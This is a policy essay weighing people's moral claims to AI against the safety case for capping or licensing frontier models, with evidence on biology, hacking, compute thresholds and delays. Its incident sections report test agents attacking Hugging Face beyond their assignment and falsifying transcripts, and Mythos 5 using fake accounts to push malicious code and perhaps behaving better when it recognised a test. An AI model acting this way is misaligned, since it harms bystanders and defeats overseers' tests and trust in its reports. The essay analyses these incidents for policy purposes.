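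The claim to a moral right is weaker for a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Such a run is so expensive that almost no individual could do one even without a ban, and the developer's interest in it is largely commercial. The possible harm is also greater. Many people who accept a right to make a hunting rifle at home would not accept a right to make a missile there, even for a careful hobbyist, because an accident or theft could kill so many neighbors. The claim to build a model similarly weakens as the model becomes more dangerous, even if the builder has good intentions.

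#### Having others push the frontier

Defenders of a cap on AI capability can't win the argument just by pointing out that people may keep today's models. Suppose a government banned every new book that was better than the ones already in the library. The ban would be outrageous, even though no reader would lose a book and readers can't demand that authors write better ones.

A ban on better books would be outrageous because better books seldom endanger anyone, so the government would have no good reason for it. A government might have a good reason to stop a model that could attack computers on its own. People have no right to progress itself, but their government owes them a reason when it blocks progress.

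### A share in the benefits

The best argument for a claim on future models is the good they could do. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, describe the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Meanwhile, women and babies elsewhere died in births that forceps could have made safer. Volvo, by contrast, let other carmakers use its 1959 three-point seat belt design without paying royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology.

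They defend this claim in several ways. Their argument from human rights applies only while people need a technology to secure basic goods such as health and education, and they think most ordinary uses of AI may not yet meet that condition. They also argue from beneficence, the duty to do great good when it requires little sacrifice, and from the unfairness of people's prospects depending so heavily on where they were born. Unlike the human rights argument, these two have no upper limit. If a stronger model would have found a cure for malaria, a cap that delayed the cure would have victims, even if they could not tell which model would have helped them.

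That is a drawback of a cap, and a government should take it into account. But the patients have a claim to the cure, not to a particular model, so a waiver for medical models might meet much of that claim. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also treat controlling a technology's risks as a separate matter. They apply their own claim only to technologies that people can expect to do enormous good, so it can't settle whether a model with a serious chance of causing a disaster is worth building.

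Their argument works better against unequal access to a model that already exists. In late June 2026, more than 100 American institutions had Mythos back while the public still lacked Fable. If that arrangement had become permanent, it would have closely resembled the Chamberlens' secret.

### Concentration of power

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing would concentrate power. He claims that no one can make a general-purpose model safe for every use, just as no one can make a pen safe for every use. A safety license would therefore leave the full model with a few companies and give everyone else a restricted service. Howard thinks such licensing is unnecessary if AI turns out to be only moderately powerful. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, he argues, the few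 organizations with full access could dominate everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to supervise them.

Howard adds that the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world. He would regulate harmful uses rather than development. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, likewise argue that the greatest risks come from the people who control technology. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* describes the lobbying for licenses as regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

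This is a better argument than the one from freedom of thought, because it gives even people who never use AI a reason to care who controls it. It is most convincing against a license that covers only public release. Schiff's MONITOR Act, for example, would exempt internal use and so leave companies with the private advantage that Howard fears. The argument is weaker against a cap on training, which keeps the stronger model from the companies too, but it would apply again if the government exempted its own military.

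Howard also wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because models cause harm only when someone uses them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, however, came from OpenAI's internal tests. Howard could call such a test a use of the model, but regulating it would require officials to supervise work inside the laboratory, which is close to what he opposes.

Publishing the weights would not make people equal either, because a model needs chips to run. Compare a home computer that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second with a company whose 100,000 chips perform 4.95 × 10¹⁹. With the same file, the company can do about

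(4.95 × 10¹⁹) ÷ 10¹⁴ ≈ 500,000

times as much work. Open weights still help universities and small firms, but governments could reduce the imbalance more directly by enforcing competition law, paying for public computing centers and supervising what companies do with their own models.

### The comparison with guns

*AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, a gun-rights newsletter that Open Source Defense published after Fable's return, accepts that AI is dangerous. It argues that the constitutional right to bear arms is therefore a better model for AI than free speech, because the right to bear arms rests on the idea that dangerous technology should be in many hands. Read as a moral argument, this appeals to self-defense and to the fear of a government that alone holds the most powerful tools.

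Mowshowitz rejects the appeal to self-defense. If attackers and defenders get the same model on the same day, the attackers can do a lot of damage before the defenders have fixed their systems. The defenders need a better model, or the same one earlier. Mowshowitz adds that defenders used to have more talent, because most skilled people do not want to be criminals, and that AI reduces the criminals' need for talent. The reply is even stronger for biology, because being able to make a virus does not protect anyone from someone else's, whereas a gun owner can hope to stop an armed attacker.

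The fear of government power is harder to answer. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the former White House adviser Dean Ball considers restricted access to frontier AI incompatible with a democratic republic. People who do much of their reading and writing with AI models are certainly vulnerable if officials can shut those models off by sending a letter. This is a good reason to keep capable models widely available and to limit what the government may do with its own models, but it does not establish a right to every model, however dangerous. Even the 2008 Supreme Court decision that recognized an individual right to keep a handgun at home accepted a tradition of forbidding people to carry "dangerous and unusual weapons".

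### A right to govern AI

In *The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) define the right as one of individuals and communities to shape and govern the AI systems that affect them, rather than a right to access AI. It includes a say in which risks are acceptable. They rank participation on four levels and put people who merely use AI as consumers on the lowest.

Later work applies the idea to cities. *The urban right to AI* (2026) claims a right to contest and jointly govern the systems that cities use to assess neighborhoods. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), which draws on a three-year project in Montréal, would let people have a system paused or shut down if it causes harm.

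On this view, voters could adopt a cap without violating anyone's right to AI. The right would count against a limit that officials imposed without public debate, such as the one Lutnick imposed in June. The view's weakness is that a majority could vote away tools that matter mostly to a minority, such as the neurodivergent users in Bye and Kuhlmann's paper, who therefore need an individual right as well as a vote.

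### How much the right weighs

Free-speech law is a poor guide to these moral questions. The First Amendment limits what the government may do to speakers and readers. It does not address how much influence a private company should have over what people believe, or what risks a developer may impose on people without their consent. The philosopher Seth Lazar made a similar point about social media in a 2023 essay, arguing that theories of free expression offer little help in deciding how the companies that control public communication should use their power.

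The main limit on a right to AI is the risk to other people, because a right to think does not include a right to put others in serious danger. *Compute is to thought as the printing press was to speech* calls restrictions paternalistic and claims that citizens with AI can look after themselves. Paternalism means restricting people for their own good, for example by banning chatbots because users may become too attached to them. But a rule against models that could help someone start an epidemic protects other people, many of whom may never use AI and none of whom can opt out of the risk.

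| Claim | Weight | What a government should show before limiting it |
|---|---|---|
| Use existing models | Strong | Good evidence of serious danger to others that filters or identity checks would not prevent |
| Run one's own copy | Strong for ordinary models, weak for those that could enable mass killing | Tests of what the model can do without its safeguards |
| Build new models | Strong for small models, modest for frontier models | A credible risk of serious harm, and a threshold well above ordinary research |
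| Have others push the frontier | Weak | A public reason that people can challenge, and an honest estimate of the benefits lost |

People still have a moral right to use, run and build tools for thinking that do not seriously endanger others. This right should count for more than a consumer's wish for a better product, because people increasingly reason and write with these tools, but for less than the freedom to hold an opinion, which no government may limit at all. If a government withdraws a model that many people depend on, it should give them time to move their work to another, unless the danger is too urgent.

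## What is the safety case for limiting capability?

Supporters of caps or licenses argue that a few companies are exposing everyone else to serious danger without consent, so governments should decide in advance which models may go ahead. Recent incidents support their claims about hacking and developers' weak control over AI agents. The evidence on biological weapons is weaker, and no one has measured the chance of the worst disasters. The argument justifies requiring developers to show evidence of safety first, but the evidence does not yet support a permanent ban.

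In steps, the argument runs:

1. Some AI capabilities could cause mass or irreversible harm.
2. Much of that harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk.
3. After a release, no one can reliably detect the harm in time or undo it.
4. Developers in competition with one another will not hold back enough.
5. Governments should therefore require permission first.

Most of these are factual claims, and the events of 2026 have tested them. The conclusion also holds only if a permission rule would work.

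### From licenses to a ban on superintelligence

Markus Anderljung and colleagues made the best-known early version of the argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They identified three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model they have released, and models can spread quickly through publication or theft. They proposed safety standards, a duty to report to regulators, and ways to enforce both, possibly including licenses.

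The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, went much further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. Signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

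Until 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had mainly supported transparency laws, because no one knew what form the risks would take and he feared that companies would waste effort on useless requirements. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos models had ended that uncertainty. He now wanted binding rules under which outside experts would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release.

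By November, Amodei also wanted officials to be able to block training and internal use, through a well-defined process that prevents secret or arbitrary decisions (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He would add a "speed limit" on the use of AI to improve AI.

Even so, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. The superintelligence statement's signers don't trust developers to reduce the risks that far without a scientific consensus. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes a position between them. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but considers even Anthropic's standards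 "woefully inadequate" for future ones. Amodei's view leads to licensing AI development, while the signers' view leads to capping it.

### Could a model cause mass harm?

#### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which were supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them made contact with one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. An error in the test had made many of these agents' tasks impossible.

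The agents often recognized that attacking another company was outside their assignment, and most carried on. The attack is good evidence that AI agents can organize themselves and harm a bystander without anyone telling them to, but it isn't evidence of mass harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack can't confirm this forecast, because a single incident doesn't show how damage grows with capability.

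#### How fast capability is growing

Capability itself is certainly growing fast. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. If the trend continues, the horizon will grow in a year by a factor of

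2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10.

The factor would be 2⁵, or 32, over the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect. Supporters of limits therefore have a good reason to want the rules in place early, because an agency that starts writing them after the first disaster may face far more capable models by the time it finishes.

A time horizon does not measure danger, however. A model that fails half the time may be useless for an attack that has to work on the first attempt, but it may still be useful to an attacker who can easily try again. Models are also weaker where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A large attack needs planning and judgment as well as code, but a human criminal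 could supply the planning and judgment.

The most extreme fear is that recursive self-improvement could leave people unable to control AI. Newsroom America also mentions a METR study suggesting that AI may have doubled the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Researchers at both organizations were also very unsure how to interpret what they had seen. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, disputes that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful system. Faster research is consistent with either view, so the study supports concern about pace much better than it supports a prediction of catastrophe.

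#### Biological weapons

The best experiment on biology found no clear danger. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either mid-2025 AI models or the internet alone. About 5 percent of the AI group (roughly four people) completed a core set of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the internet-only group (roughly five). The difference could easily be due to chance.

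Because so few people finished, the trial could also have missed a real effect. The researchers' best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but their data fit anything from about a quarter less likely to more than 2.6 times as likely. The trial shows that good written answers don't quickly turn a novice into a competent laboratory worker. It can't show what a December 2026 model would do, or how much AI would help someone who already has laboratory training.

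Evidence on newer models comes mostly from their developers. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher biology threshold, which covers help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which covers existing weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, though the Mythos 5.2 result also undercuts the company's own warnings. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz accepted that result but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

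The evidence of danger today is therefore stronger for hacking, but biology is more frightening. Amodei points out that attackers have a greater advantage over defenders in biology than in hacking, and that a biological catastrophe could be much more severe. A software company can fix a flaw overnight, but no one can protect eight billion people from a new pathogen that quickly.

### Could anyone detect or undo the harm?

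The third premise depends heavily on how a developer releases a model. Nobody can recall published weights, but Anthropic shut off Fable within hours of receiving Lutnick's letter. A government can therefore wait until after release to act more often when the model stays on a company's servers. Even then, shutting off the model would not eliminate a virus that someone had already made with its help.

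Detection is difficult in both cases. Only a handful of OpenAI's 1,200 agents considered alerting the company, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, though only on a small scale. The investigators had six days at OpenAI to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often wrong.

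The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also had an incident the same month. During its hacking tests, models took action against real people who had nothing to do with the tests (AISI, 2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

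*Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the institute found unauthorized actions in ten of 122 runs of one challenge by several models. Anthropic counted nine such runs among the 43 that used Mythos 5, or about 21 percent. That rate is high, but we can infer little from it about everyday use, because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off their developers' safety filters. The institute also admitted that its test design partly enabled the behavior.

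The institute's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), is more worrying for anyone who wants to license models through tests. It recreated the situation in simulations, where Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The study found similar results in other companies' models. An official who only interviewed such a model could get the right answer to every question and approve it.

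Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the models behaved well because they recognized a test, passing it would be much weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

OpenAI and the institute both uncovered these incidents within weeks, before anyone suffered serious harm, so "cannot detect" is still too strong. But both incidents happened during testing, which makes them a stronger argument for supervising experiments than for requiring a license to release.

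### Would developers hold back on their own?

After the attack on Hugging Face, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard idea from economics. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. Each still has a reason to race, because it can take customers from a rival that slows down and would otherwise fall behind a rival that races. Both therefore race and get the result they like less.

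Amodei's conduct illustrates the problem. He announced in November that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. Yet he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI*, citing Reuters). A company that regards itself as unusually careful is volunteering to wait less than a quarter of the minimum time it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. Anthropic also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

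Earlier appeals for restraint had little effect. In 2023, tens of thousands of people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause the development of powerful new models for six months. No binding pause followed, and Musk publicly launched a competing AI company a few months later, according to Gizmodo.

But real companies have more options than the two in the example. They can watch each other's behavior, and a disaster would hurt them too. OpenAI paused model training after the Hugging Face attack, even though a rival might have gained from the delay. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices because job candidates and customers care about them. His evidence is mainly his own experience of recruiting, but the effect is plausible for practices that cost little.

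It is less plausible for delays that would make a company lose its lead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than occasional decisions to slow down. OpenAI has also argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Established companies may benefit from rules that burden newcomers, so their support for regulation doesn't prove that it is needed. Their admission that they can't restrain one another is more convincing, because by making it they also invite limits on themselves.

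Lawsuits give companies a reason to be careful without requiring them to get permission first. Amodei wants to keep companies liable for harm but thinks liability isn't enough. The main reason, which the economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984, is that a company has too little incentive to prevent harm that would cost more than everything it owns, because it can't pay more than that. A victim's family also can't sue effectively if no one can trace an epidemic to a particular model.

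### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which the modern economy depends on but which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. The comparison makes rules that require approval in advance look ordinary, but regulators of those products can measure much more than AI regulators can.

A drug regulator can compare patients who took a drug with similar patients who didn't. If 3,000 patients take it and none has a particular side effect, the regulator can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below

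3 ÷ 3,000 = 1 in 1,000.

An AI evaluator could likewise run a model 3,000 times without seeing an attack. But if companies then used the model for a million tasks a day, an attack rate just below 1 in 1,000 would still mean almost 1,000 attacks a day. The calculation also assumes that each run is independent and that the test resembles real use. Neither assumption held at OpenAI, where one agent set up a message board that drew in hundreds of others. Both may also fail for a model that can recognize a test, since it may behave better during the test, unlike a patient's liver in a clinical trial.

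American aviation rules require catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be extremely unlikely, and engineers aim for less than one in a billion flight hours. They can't test for that directly, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years, so they measure how often individual parts fail and combine the numbers. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This method doesn't work for an AI model, because its behavior comes from billions of weights acting together, and the weights don't have individual failure rates to combine.

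Crash investigators also have legal power to demand evidence. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI by invitation, and the company could remove confidential information from their report. They acknowledged that concern about discouraging future invitations influenced how they wrote it. METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs caused an agent's misbehavior and whether the developer's remedy would work, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

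Nuclear regulators face the problem most similar to AI's because they also have to prevent accidents too rare and severe to learn about by trial and error. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark is less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Its risk estimates can be wrong, but they start from well-understood physics, and a thick containment building stands between a damaged core and the public. AI developers have no equally dependable barrier, as OpenAI learned when agents that should have been isolated began organizing.

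Much of aviation's knowledge came from disasters. Mark and Scher trace the Federal Aviation Administration to the 1956 collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon, which killed 128 people. They argue that waiting to learn from a disaster may be fatal with an AI system more capable than people. Critics can answer that licensing makes little sense until officials know what to measure, because until then they would be guessing which models to refuse. Analogies can't settle this disagreement, which depends on whether developers should have to wait until officials know more or the public should bear the risk of models released before then.

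### Imposing risk on other people

Supporters of limits say the public should not bear the risks of powerful AI unless someone can justify them. They make the same argument to people who claim a right to build or use it, noting that a farmer in Kenya who never uses AI could still die in an epidemic that a model helped start in Europe.

People impose risks on one another all the time; every driver, for example, might kill a pedestrian. In 2003 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a way to tell which of these risks are acceptable. He argued that each person has a right not to be exposed to danger by others, but that this right can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair system that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians accept traffic because they also ride in cars and eat food that trucks deliver, and because drivers must have licenses and insurance.

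Today's chatbots arguably pass this test, since more than a billion people use AI and the added danger from an ordinary conversation is tiny. A training run that might produce an uncontrollable model is much harder to defend. The model's owners would take a large share of the profit, while people everywhere would share the risk, and most of them can't vote in the country where the training takes place. Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes very badly strengthens the demand for justification. But the estimate concerns the whole future of AI, so a regulator can't use it to judge how dangerous any particular model is.

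The Kenyan farmer didn't consent to a cap either, and might lose a child to malaria if the cap delayed a cure. Supporters of limits can reply that developers create the danger of a catastrophe, while a cap only leaves an existing disease in place. Many people consider causing harm worse than failing to prevent it, but a government that blocks a willing developer does more than fail to prevent harm.

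The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a community could forbid someone with epilepsy to drive, even though that person might never cause an accident. He thought the community should then compensate them for the disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis. Similarly, a government that withholds a dangerous model from researchers could pay for their access to a safer one. Supporters of limits seldom discuss compensation, though it would make their position fairer.

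### When precaution proves too much

Critics object that anyone can justify almost any restriction by imagining a sufficiently terrible disaster. Suppose a training run has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 8.

By this calculation, the run is as bad as an accident certain to kill eight people, even if someone made up the probability. Someone could use the same reasoning to forbid a new telescope because it might attract hostile aliens.

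The June order against Fable shows that this concern is practical, since officials and Anthropic disputed how serious the danger was. A government that may act on any conceivable risk has little need to explain its decisions. Rozenshtein calls the officials' letter "standardless" and notes that it arrived only days after Amodei had asked for a blocking power with protection against arbitrary use.

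Precaution can also cause deaths. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict rule against taking uncertain risks would forbid everything, including the precautions. Kharecha and Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution, mostly by replacing coal. Stopping every reactor until no one doubted their safety could therefore have killed far more people than it saved. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that scientists learned to cure a few years later.

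Supporters of limits can make a better case without calculations based on invented numbers. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued that avoiding the worst outcome is reasonable only when the threat is realistic, reliable probabilities are unavailable, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care relatively little about what they would gain by taking the risk. The first condition excludes threats such as hostile aliens. After the Hugging Face attack, the threat of AI agents escaping control and damaging essential computer systems probably meets the first three conditions.

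The last condition is the hardest to meet. Someone who mainly expects better chatbots may give up the benefits easily, but a patient with an incurable cancer may not. The argument for a limit is therefore strongest if people can still get most of the benefits, for example through a waiver for medical models.

Gardiner's conditions also explain why a limit needs a way to end. A ban that lasts until scientists reach a broad consensus could last forever, because a determined minority can always disagree. A license with a published test gives developers a goal, but only if evaluators can design a valid test. Supporters often add that a government can lift an unnecessary limit later, whereas no one can reverse a catastrophe. This difference matters for humanity as a whole, but lifting a limit later does not help the people who died while it was in force.

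## Would a cap or license work well enough to justify the restriction?

Requiring a license to release frontier models could probably protect against the models' worst uses for a few months, and for some dangers no milder rule would work as well. A compute cap in a single country would slow AI progress there without stopping it, and the cap would become less effective every year unless officials kept lowering it. Whether either rule would do enough good to justify the restriction depends mainly on how dangerous the next models are and how well people use the extra time.

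A rule that doesn't work is hard to defend, legally or morally. Narrow tailoring and proportionality both require a reasonable fit between a rule and its aim. Under both, courts also consider milder alternatives, although intermediate scrutiny does not require the mildest one. Morally, a researcher who loses a useful model for the sake of other people's safety has a fair complaint if nobody ends up safer. But a rule can be worth having even if it works imperfectly, as speed limits do.

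### Thresholds age

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates of how fast this happens. One of them, from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, is that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which is slightly less than a threefold fall each year. If C₀ is the compute an ability takes today and g is the yearly factor, then after t years it takes

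C = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years.

Estimates that include more recent models are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and got a factor of 16 or 60, depending on the averaging method. In February 2026, Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI guessed a factor of 10 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. These figures include post-training, which the older estimate leaves out. Ho suspects that better training data, including the output of stronger models, explains much of the gain.

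| Yearly fall in compute needed | Estimate | Compute needed after two years, starting from 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | Models from 2012 to 2023 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 10²⁴ |
| 16-fold | MIRI, lower figure | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| 60-fold | MIRI, higher figure | 2.8 × 10²² |

None of these numbers is reliable. Ho, who contributed to some of the earlier estimates, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", because companies rarely publish their training compute and some models do better on standard tests than in real use. But even the slowest rate in the table would make a fixed threshold badly out of date within a few years.

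Compute spent on running a model weakens training thresholds further. A model can make up for less training by trying a problem many times or reasoning for longer. *Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ if it can make repeated attempts. If training also became three times as efficient each year, the figure would fall to about 10²³ within two years. Running a model this heavily costs money and may need a large cluster that officials can watch, but the example shows how a developer could stay under a training cap and still sell a model that behaves like one above it.

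The obvious reply is to keep lowering the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points out that the European Commission can already revise the AI Act's threshold without new legislation, and suggests using capability tests to decide where to set it. That answers researcher Sara Hooker's criticism, reported in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

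But lower thresholds affect more people. At half its peak speed, the chip in the European Commission's example would need about 56 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the run would cost about $112 million, which only a large company could afford. A run of 10²⁴ operations would cost about $1.1 million, which a university might be able to afford. If a government lowers its cap as a dangerous ability comes to require less computation, the cap becomes harder to justify because it restricts more people who have no dangerous purpose.

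A compute threshold becoming outdated matters much less if a rule only has to identify the leading developers. They will probably keep using more compute than others, so regulators can still use the threshold to decide whom to test. A cap is harder to make work because it has to prevent anyone from developing a particular ability.

A cap also leaves developers free to do more with the compute they are allowed. Suppose the largest training runs would otherwise grow fourfold a year while efficiency improved tenfold. Without a cap, developers would gain as much each year as if they had 40 times the compute, and with one, as if they had 10 times. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, the cap slows progress by

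1 − (log 10 ÷ log 40) ≈ 38 percent.

The real effect could be larger, because some improvements help big models most. Epoch AI describes experiments in which researchers replaced an older kind of network with a transformer, the design behind today's language models. The change cut the compute needed 6.3-fold in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. If many improvements work this way, limiting scale also limits efficiency gains.

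*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) supports compute limits but says that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require restricting research too. One suggestion is to keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. The need to restrict research is a serious problem for a lasting cap in the United States, because those are the restrictions courts are most likely to strike down.

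### Other developers catch up

A national rule also achieves less if people can soon download an equally capable model from abroad. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models' scores on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A publicly available closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

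The gap looks longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months in October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months for models it tested earlier in the year, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Raschka's figures also leave out models that companies have not released, so open-weight models trail the true frontier by more than the public scores suggest.

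If Congress required a license for American models, someone who wanted a dangerous one might therefore have to wait only a few months for a foreign substitute, which might also be cheap to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

Still, AISI considers those months useful, because cybersecurity companies can use the closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. A few months would help much less against a new pathogen.

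The objection also depends on foreign developers keeping their pace if American ones slowed down, and they might not, because some of them learn from American models. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that three Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A White House adviser also accused Moonshot of building an earlier Kimi model by distilling Fable. If these allegations are right, a cap on the leading American developers would also slow some Chinese ones, though it is unclear by how much, since Chinese companies also have capable researchers and growing supplies of their own chips.

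Customers may switch to rival suppliers before those suppliers' technology catches up. The day after the June 2026 order against Fable, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model and advertised access without borders. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promised a model without "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, treat these announcements as responses to the order. Z.ai cannot have built its model overnight, so the order helped it only with marketing. But a foreign hospital that has lost access to a model without warning has a good reason to choose one it can run itself.

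Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* makes a similar argument about American open-weight models. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and according to the article, a ban on American releases would probably send more users to them. The United States would then have less influence over the safety of the models people use.

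These arguments are stronger against sudden bans than against a predictable test before launch. Graylin and Rosenwasser themselves favor regulation at home, and point out that Chinese developers have stayed competitive even though they must pass a government review. That review does not limit capability, so China's example supports a release license but gives little evidence for or against a cap.

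### How much time a delay buys

A legally required pause in AI development can delay dangerous capabilities by much less time than the pause lasts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a forecast from the AI Futures Project's model of the effect of Anthropic's decision to postpone a pretraining run by six weeks. The model predicts a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, which the forecasters consider a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research and its competitors' work continue in the meantime.

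Waiting periods before companies may use a new model for their own AI research look more effective. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait after every improvement would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

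The two results are not independent, and both are forecasts about a kind of research that nobody has yet observed, so the comparison between the measures is more informative than the exact number of days. Postponing one training run does little to slow AI if the experiments that lead to the next one continue. A legislature that wants to slow AI would therefore achieve more by limiting research compute or the use of new models in research.

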